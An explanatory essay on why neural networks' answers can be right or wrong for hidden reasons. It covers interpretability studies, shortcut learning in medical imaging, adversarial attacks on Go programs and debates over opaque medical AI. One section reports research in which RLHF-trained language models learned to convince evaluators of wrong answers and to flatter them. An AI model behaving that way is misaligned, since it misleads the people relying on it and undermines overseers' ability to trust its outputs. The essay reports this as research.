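Features can share units with much less interference in larger networks than in the pentagon. A layer of n units has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on reading networks, describes such a network as a compressed version of a larger imaginary one in which each unit stands for a single concept. It also describes an attempt to avoid this sharing by training networks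 with a different activation function, which gave more units a single meaning but made others harder to interpret.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in some networks and found that small networks can calculate with features stored this way. They call it "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks. But superposition fits what researchers see in real networks, and people who inspect large language models now mostly look for combinations of units instead of single ones.

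### A correct method that nobody designed

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in full what the weights do in one small network, and described it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained the network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network was a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, with 512 hidden units and more than 200,000 weights. It received each of the 113 numbers as a separate label, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

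The researchers found their first clue to the network's method when they plotted a unit's value against the numbers being added and saw it rise and fall in even waves. From there they worked out the whole procedure.

1. The network turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes a × k/113 of a full turn, where k is a fixed whole number, and the network stores the angle as a sine and a cosine.
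2. It adds the two angles by combining their sines and cosines, using the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it rotates back by the angle for c and takes the cosine of what is left. If c is the right answer nothing is left, and the cosine is 1, the highest value a cosine can have.
4. It does this for five values of k at once and adds up the results. The candidate with the highest total is its answer.

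With k = 1, the number 100 becomes 318.6° and 50 becomes 159.3°. They add up to 477.9°, which is a full turn plus 117.9°, and 117.9° is the angle for 37. The network needs no special step for sums of 113 or more, because a full turn ends at the point on the circle where it started.

With a single value of k, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones. If k were 1, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998 and the right answer would score 1. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows how these separate three candidate answers to 100 + 50 if all five count equally.

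| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 72 | −0.52 | 0.54 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.49 |

For k = 42 alone, 72 is almost indistinguishable from 37. The other four values of k rule it out.

People can see patterns in almost anything, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account by interfering with the network. When they removed the waves for the five key values from its output, the network was reduced to guessing. When they kept those waves and removed all the others, the loss fell by 70%, so the others had been adding slight noise. A short formula based on a single value of k closely matched the behaviour of each of 433 of the 512 hidden units, and replacing those units with their formulas did not change the accuracy.

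The engineers wrote the training procedure and chose the task, but they put no trigonometry into the network. Its answers did not reveal its method. For about the first 1,400 sweeps through the training pairs, the network memorised them. Over the next 8,000 sweeps the rotation method took shape, but the loss on the held-out pairs stayed high. Then the network lost its memorised answers and the held-out results suddenly improved, which researchers call grokking. Its answers to the training pairs were correct throughout this period, first from memory and later by calculation. The change depended on a penalty for large weights, like the one in AlphaGo Zero's loss, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than a memorised table.

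*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same sums. So even when the task is simple arithmetic and every answer is right, the answers do not show which rule produced them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) separates the question of what the finished network does with its waves from the question of how training finds them from random weights. The second question needed its own theory, which came years after researchers had read the method from the weights.

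Engineers may not be able to repeat this success on a large flood network. The analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network had one simple task and one method for doing it. Nanda and colleagues also knew what correct addition looks like and could use existing mathematics to recognise the method. For a river, there may be no known mathematics that would help engineers do this.

### When the reason is a thousand small reasons

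The rotation method can be described in four steps once somebody has found it. Other good rules may have no short version because they add up many weak cues.

Suppose a forecaster has 101 cues about tomorrow, such as the wind direction, the colour of the water and the level of a particular well. Each cue points to "flood" or "no flood" and is right 55% of the time, whether or not a flood is coming. Each errs independently of the others. The forecaster goes with the majority. For n cues that are each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

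P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cues are right. With three cues, all three are right with probability 0.55³ = 0.166, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.408. The majority is therefore right 57% of the time, which is hardly better than one cue, but the advantage grows with the number of cues.

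| Independent cues, each right 55% of the time | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

With 101 cues, about 56 are right on an average day, and the number typically varies by about 5 from day to day. A majority is 51, so ordinary bad luck can still make the forecast wrong. With 1,001 cues, about 551 are right on average, and the number typically varies by only 16. A majority is 501, so the forecast is wrong only if the number falls more than 50 below average, which is very rare.

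A single artificial unit can compute this vote. Each cue enters as +1 for a flood or −1 for no flood, all with equal weight, and the unit predicts a flood if the total is positive. If the cues differ in quality but are independent, the best weight for each is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cue is right. A cue that is right 55% of the time gets a weight of 0.20, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, as much as about eleven of the weaker cues. If floods and dry days are equally common, passing the weighted total through the sigmoid gives a calibrated probability of a flood.

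Suppose 56 cues point to a flood and 45 point the other way. The lead of 11 gives a flood probability of 0.90. If an official asks for the reason, the forecaster can only hand over the full list, including the 45 cues that favour staying at home. Removing any one of the 56 lowers the probability only to 0.88, so no single cue is the reason. With 1,001 cues, the majority forecast is nearly always right, but a particular cue changes the result only when the other 1,000 split evenly, which happens about once in 6,000 cases.

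All this holds only if the cues are independent. If all 101 cues were readings of the same gauge, they would be right or wrong together, and the majority would be right 55% of the time. In a milder case, 1,001 cues fall into 11 groups of 91, and the cues within a group always agree. The vote is then only as accurate as a vote of 11 independent cues, which is right 63% of the time, compared with 99.9% for 1,001 independent cues. Real cues about a river overlap like this, since neighbouring rain gauges record the same storm.

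A weakness that all the cues share is harder to notice. Suppose each cue is right 60% of the time on nine days in ten, but only 10% of the time on the tenth day, when ice has jammed the river. The average is still 55%. A vote of 1,001 cues is almost certain to be right on the ordinary days and almost certain to be wrong on the icy ones, so it is right 90% of the time. Adding more cues with the same weakness will not raise that figure, and a lopsided vote on an icy day makes the wrong forecast look more certain.

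Dependence between cues can also help if they tend to fail on different days. If three cues are each right two days in three and fail independently, the majority is right 74% of the time. If exactly one of the three fails each day, the majority is always right. Training tends somewhat to produce such combinations, because it adjusts each weight to reduce the total error that the others leave.

With this kind of evidence, a network has two advantages over a person. It can combine thousands of cues at once, whereas a person who has to name and check each one can manage only a few. It can also learn from cues that are too weak for anyone to notice. In 400 cases, a cue that is right 55% of the time would be right about 220 times, and a coin would be right about 200 times, give or take 10. A forecaster who sees one flood every few years will never detect the difference. A network given thousands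 of records can, because the cue pushes its weight slightly more often in one direction than the other. The network needs those records, so it has a much better chance of beating people this way in medical imaging, which has vast archives, than on a single river that seldom floods.

### What a photograph of the eye reveals

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This was a good test of unexplained knowledge because a patient's sex is usually on record, so anyone can check the answers. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote that the result had "captivated the interest of many ophthalmologists", but that nobody had yet replicated it.

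The network scored an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, chosen at random, it would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97 times in 100. It does not mean that 97% of its individual answers were right, although *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports the figure both as an AUC and as the percentage of correct answers. The photographs also revealed a patient's age to within 3.3 years on average and systolic blood pressure to within 11 units. They revealed much less about smoking, with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

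Other teams took up the task, so the finding rests on more than one network. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) published *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults in Singapore to compare different parts of the retina. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a study of schoolchildren, lists a network with an AUC of 0.93 alongside the original result.

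Finding out what the networks respond to has been harder. One approach is a heat map, which colours the parts of a photograph that most affected the output. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the responsible features as still "elusive", even after researchers tried heat maps and quantitative analysis.

Another approach is to study the eye instead of the network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* measured features that ophthalmologists already had names for, such as the angles of the blood vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), and the colour around it. Women's retinas were on average slightly greener and bluer, their discs were more oval, and one artery ran closer to the centre of vision. A weighted sum of such measurements predicted sex with an AUC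 of 0.78 in young adults.

Several weak cues seem to add up to a fair guess. But 0.78 is well short of 0.93 or 0.97, though the comparison is imperfect because the networks trained on much larger collections of photographs of other people. The gap may come from features that nobody has named, from better measurement of the known ones, or from both. Part of the signal could even come from how clinics took the photographs rather than from the eye. Until someone can identify what the networks respond to, a high score on photographs from the same clinics cannot show how much of the signal comes from the eye.

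### Move 37 and the grandmasters

People can easily check the answer in the retina case, even though they can't explain it, but in a board game an expert may doubt the answer itself. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised Lee Sedol and the commentators. The journal version of the grandmaster study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), calls the move exceptionally strong and treats it as a leading example of knowledge that a machine has and people do not.

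Like its successors, AlphaGo searched ahead and averaged its estimates of many possible continuations. Someone looking for the reason for move 37 could have printed those continuations with their values, much as the forecaster can print a list of cues, but no single continuation justified the move. AlphaGo won the game, but that is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because it was one move among many. A stronger test would be to play many games from the same position, with and without the move, and compare the results.

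One surprising move also does not show whether people could learn the idea behind it. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's units, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that people did not already have.

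They treated a concept as a direction, meaning a combination of units like the rows in the flood table. They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, so that any concept they found would be one the program had learned late in training. For each position, the search supplied a best line of play and some worse ones. The team then looked for a combination of as few units as possible whose value was higher throughout the best line than in the worse ones.

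To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The team discarded a further 27.1% of those that remained because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

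The human pupils were four grandmasters, including current and former holders of world championship titles. Each tried 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The journal version gives these scores.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
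| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, or 7 out of 16. The journal version counts 15 puzzles but still reports the preprint's improvement of 6 points, although the improvement calculated from its own numbers is 9. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

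One of the puzzles shows what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This looks like a wasted move, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained in ordinary chess terms what it achieved. This player had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

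Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts that the team tried to teach, stayed the same on three and fell on two. One that failed involved gaining space on the board while behind in material. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle later rejected the right pawn advance because it seemed to let Black keep the extra material.

The evidence is thin. The study had only four players, and the fourth improved by a single puzzle. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set could easily have been slightly less difficult. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how far chance might have shifted the average. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. By the usual formula, those results imply a standard error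 of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than they report.

After a dozen puzzles with strange solutions, the grandmasters may also have learned a more general habit of looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious ideas. They guarded against a similar problem with the weaker copy of AlphaZero by training it on randomly chosen positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied a comparison set.

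The study counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. A player who found a different move of equal strength got no credit, and any mistake by AlphaZero would have counted as correct. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human player, so its choice is a reasonable standard, but the scores measure agreement with the program rather than quality of play. In the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so their scores may understate how much they had noticed, though a player can notice a move without understanding why it is best.

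Even where the teaching worked, it did not produce a written rule. Schut and colleagues describe the concepts but warn that their descriptions may be incomplete, and they admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters learned from examples, as the network had, and could then explain particular moves in their own words because they already knew a lot about chess and had time to study AlphaZero's continuations. Officials with a few hours to act on a flood warning would have neither advantage.

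## How the same learning produces wrong answers for hidden reasons

Gradient descent strengthens any pattern that predicts the recorded answers, whether or not the pattern is a good reason for them. Suppose the flood network has two extra inputs that feed straight into the score. One is 1 when the river upstream is high. The other is 1 when a duty officer types in the gauge reading by hand, which happens mostly in storms, when the automatic link fails. On the example day both inputs are 1, the output is 0.55 and the town floods. The error signal is −0.45, so both weights have a slope of −0.45 and rise by the same amount.

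The irrelevant cue can also slow the learning of the useful one. If typed readings predict floods so well that the output on flood days reaches 0.98, the error signal shrinks to −0.02, and the weight for the upstream river gets less than a twentieth of its former correction. Tests on held-out days from the same station will not reveal the problem, because officers typed in readings on those days too, but it will appear when somebody repairs the link.

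### The hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for shortcuts of this kind in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana University's network. Mount Sinai's share was high partly because most of its X-rays came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and partly because its labels included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as possible.

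The team trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, then measured its AUC on held-out X-rays.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The network scored higher on the two hospitals together than on either one alone. AUC is based on pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In about 73% of the pairs in the combined data, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. In another 25%, both patients come from the same hospital, and a guess is right half the time. Knowing only the hospital should therefore give an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ranked the patients this way, without using the images, and got 0.861.

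The team trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the test X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The network detected the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but cropping them out would not have prevented this, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital to predict the disease, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The researchers had changed only how well the hospital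 predicted the disease, so this is strong evidence of a shortcut.

The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The original network had probably learned something about pneumonia as well, since it scored higher there than networks trained at a single hospital, which reached 0.725 and 0.756. But its test score made it look much better than it was.

Training and testing a network at one hospital does not remove the danger. One network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia. The team noticed the differences in the images only after looking through them by hand.

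A change of setting can also mislead a network that takes no shortcut. Suppose a network looks only at the lungs, is calibrated at Mount Sinai, and outputs 0.5 for some X-ray. At Indiana far fewer patients have pneumonia, so the same image means something else:

odds at Indiana = odds at Mount Sinai × (0.010/0.990) / (0.342/0.658) ≈ 1 × 0.02

The true probability there is about 2%, although the network still ranks patients as well as before. A flood-warning network used on a river that rarely floods would give too many warnings for the same reason.

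During the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The 408 positive images came from a collection that volunteers and researchers could assemble from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH, so any difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. Their networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

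DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to see what the networks responded to. When they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive X-ray's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, because patients in the positive collection tended to sit or stand differently.

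They also warn that a network can pass a test at new hospitals and still be using a shortcut. Networks can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, as they can from an image of the retina, even at unfamiliar hospitals. If men were more likely than women to test positive at every hospital, a network could use sex to improve its score at all of them without detecting any disease.

Collecting data more carefully helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes tests of whether irrelevant differences, such as image sharpness or contrast, can separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays in a collection. These differences could separate them in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Such tests find only differences that somebody thought to look for. *A Pipeline for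 Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that just adding X-rays may not help, and names shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models.

### The patients with asthma

Even a real pattern, one that doesn't come from a scanner or marker, can lead to a dangerous decision. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a single artificial unit with a sigmoid. Another program in the project produced written rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

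The rule was true of the records because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Suppose 20% of patients with asthma would die at home, 5% die in intensive care, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The records would show only the 5% death rate for patients with asthma, so a network trained on them would rate these patients as safe to send home, where their risk is 20%. A test on held-out patients would confirm the 5%, because doctors had sent those patients to intensive care too.

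The project's researchers inferred from a less accurate program, which had learned this rule, that the networks must have learned it too, but nobody found it inside the networks. They never used the networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as removing that input, but could not tell what other patterns needed correcting.

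Later work supports that worry. About twenty years afterwards, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients from the project to train a model that people can read. It too rated asthma as lowering the risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds heart disease to the list and reports the researchers' belief that the 1990s network had learned these patterns without anyone noticing. That is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by examining the network.

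A good defence of the networks is that they predicted who would die given the care that hospitals normally provided, and for that question "low risk" was the correct answer for patients with asthma. A hospital could use such predictions to find patients who die despite standard care and may need more. The problem is not specific to asthma, because the records do not show what would have happened to any patient without treatment. If the records had included each patient's treatment, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. On this view, the mistake was using the prediction to decide who should get care, and the remedy is to test a system on the decision it will inform, whether or not people can read it. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) accepts part of this argument. He describes the readable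 model as a good one for health insurers that needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The defence is correct that the learning itself had not gone wrong, since the readable model found the same pattern. It is weaker on how anyone would have noticed the danger, which did not show in the test scores. People noticed it because a rule in plain words contradicted what doctors knew, but they might have missed a misleading rule that matched their expectations. To test the actual decision, a hospital would have had to send some patients with asthma home and see how many died, which would have been unethical.

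An evacuation could go wrong in the same way. If the authorities always evacuated the lowest street first, few people would have died there, and a network trained on past deaths could rate it the safest street in town.

### Cost in place of need

The pneumonia project at least recorded the outcome it was meant to predict. Often the outcome of interest hasn't been recorded, and engineers train a system on a substitute. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The programme was for people with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care.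 The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile.

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than for White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles to getting care, such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs could not help because the cost figures themselves reflected unequal care.

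In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models in the same way on different targets. Among the patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up.

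The researchers' account does not establish whether the original algorithm was a neural network, but the result holds either way. Any model that predicts these costs accurately will rank Black patients too low for their level of illness, and making its cost predictions more accurate will not help. The researchers needed to know what the model predicted and to compare its scores with the patients' health, but they did not have to read its weights. Outsiders rarely get both the scores and the data behind them.

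### Positions that self-play did not prepare for

In Go, the target is exactly what people want, because the rules decide who won. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights.

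Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a hand-written rule about passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. It learned to exploit a different weakness by leading KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring.

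| KataGo's search for each move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 simulations | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, each move takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware.

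Even amateur Go players beat the attacker. A Go expert on the team learned its method by studying its games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other players have used the same method against several leading programs.

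For most of a typical losing game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. This estimate may be accurate when KataGo plays against itself. But game results can correct a wrong estimate only if training reaches positions where the error matters, and KataGo's style of play had evidently not led it to enough of them.

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a network released the following May. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing as before. It won 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 simulations a move, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. Training on these positions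 had made KataGo harder to beat without removing the weakness, though Wang and colleagues think that much more of this training might make an attack require too much computing to be practical.

The danger is greater where people gain from fooling a system, as in fraud detection, because they search for its weaknesses. Nobody does this to a network that forecasts floods, but a wildfire or a dam failure can produce conditions far from anything in the records, and the network may still assign its forecasts as much confidence as usual.

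### Answers trained to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human approval, or on a learned judge's prediction of it. People approve of answers that look right, but some of those answers are wrong. Suppose people approve 90% of right answers when they are well explained and 50% when they are badly explained. For wrong answers, suppose the rates are 70% and 10%.

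| The model's answers | Right | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of all four kinds | 50% | 55% |
| All well explained, half of them right | 50% | 80% |
| All right, all badly explained | 100% | 50% |

Training on approval favours the second row over the third. A model that moves from the first row to the second has learned nothing more about its subject, but the judges reject only 30% of its wrong answers, down from 60%.

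*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar effect in question answering and programming. Models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. For comparison, the researchers also trained models that were rewarded only for giving the correct answer or writing a program that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this training did not improve the explanations, which were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to mark the answers as "unsure".

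The same mechanism can produce flattery. If judges are more likely to approve answers that agree with them, training on their approval makes the model more likely to agree. An official who hopes to avoid an evacuation might ask a chatbot about the flood warning and get a well-written argument for waiting. The quality of the argument would be weak evidence that waiting was safe, because training had rewarded the model for being convincing.

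### Why the two kinds of answer look alike

AlphaGo's move 37 surprised experts, and KataGo's failure to save its ring of stones would too, but only KataGo's choice was a blunder. Both programs had superb records and made choices that people would not have made, and no one could read the reasons from the programs' weights.

The flood network with the two extra inputs raises the same problem. Suppose one version relies on the upstream river and another on typed readings. The two give the same forecast on 990 of 1,000 held-out days, and each is right on five of the other ten, so they have the same score. On a stormy night when the link is down and the river upstream is high, both may output 0.97. The authorities cannot tell from the output or the record which version they have. If somebody repairs the link before the next flood, the first version will still give a warning and the second may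 not.

A useful test has to include days on which the two cues disagree, such as storms in which the link keeps working, because more days like those in the records would not separate them. Zech and colleagues did the equivalent by making pneumonia equally common at both hospitals, and DeGrave and colleagues did it by swapping the markers. Both groups already suspected the hospital or the markers, but the authorities may have no reason to ask who typed in the gauge readings.

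## Judging unexplained advice by its record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. In both cases they judged the drug by what happened to the patients who took it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge opaque networks in the same way. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard restate his argument and respond to it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). London thinks patients have more reason to care whether a system works than whether their doctor knows how. A doctor who prefers a less accurate system because people can follow it exposes patients to extra mistakes. London calls a blanket preference of this kind a "lethal prejudice" if no other benefit makes up for those mistakes.

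### Testing instead of explaining

Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting explanations that were easy to follow but that trials later showed to be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that it did not. Doctors later gave women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy and a transplant of their own bone marrow, based on another plausible theory that turned out to be wrong. In a trial of vitamin supplements for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not, and the organisers stopped the trial early.

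London wants regulators to approve even accurate networks only for particular uses, as they approve drugs for particular conditions. Developers would test a network on the exact decision it is meant to inform, compare it with what doctors do now, and keep checking it afterwards. The pneumonia networks of the 1990s would have failed this standard, because nobody had tested them on the choice of whom to send home.

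The comparison with aspirin is weaker in one respect, because a tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a network's answers can depend on the scanner, the share of patients who are ill, and the version of the weights installed. An approval would have to specify all of these. London's proposal is compatible with this, since he asks for tests on several datasets that reflect the variety of real hospitals.

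In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a more general position, computational reliabilism, for computer simulations too complex for anyone to check step by step. They argue that people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it usually gives correct results, whether or not they can follow the process. They list four grounds for thinking a process reliable, so a run of correct answers is only part of the case. Engineers may have checked the program against its specification and against measurements. Its results may hold up when someone varies the assumptions. Methods of the same kind may have a history of success and failure. Experts in the field may vouch for how the program was built and used.

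A well-known difficulty for reliabilism is that the same answer comes from many processes at once. A flood forecast comes from a specific network with specific weights, but also from neural networks in general and from forecasting this river in winter. These processes have different success rates, and reliabilism does not determine which rate the town should use.

Hatherley and colleagues object instead that London moves too quickly from accurate outputs to healthier patients. They accept that doctors use treatments nobody can explain, and they do not want to ban opaque systems, but they point out that doctors have to act on an output before it helps anyone. Experts often reject a system's advice, especially if they have seen the system make a mistake or think it opaque. Suppose an opaque system detects 95 of 100 cancers that doctors would otherwise miss, and doctors act on 80% of its alerts,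 so they treat 76 patients. If a simpler system detects 90 and doctors act on 90% of its alerts, they treat 81.

This is a good argument against relying on accuracy figures alone, but London can accept it, because he asks for trials that measure patients' health. When a trial gives an opaque system to working doctors, the result includes the effects of their distrust and misreadings. Another trial could test whether a simpler system would do more good. The objection is strongest where nobody has run such a trial, and in 2023 Hatherley and colleagues could still point to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate systems had benefited patients.

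### A trial with real patients

Sweden's MASAI trial has since provided some of that evidence. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods of breast cancer screening. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the other, a neural network gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. They used the score and the network's marks on suspicious areas as a guide.

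The new way might have detected extra cancers that would never have caused harm, so a higher count would not have proved that it was better. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. The Lancet published the final results in January 2026.

| | With the network | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
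| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

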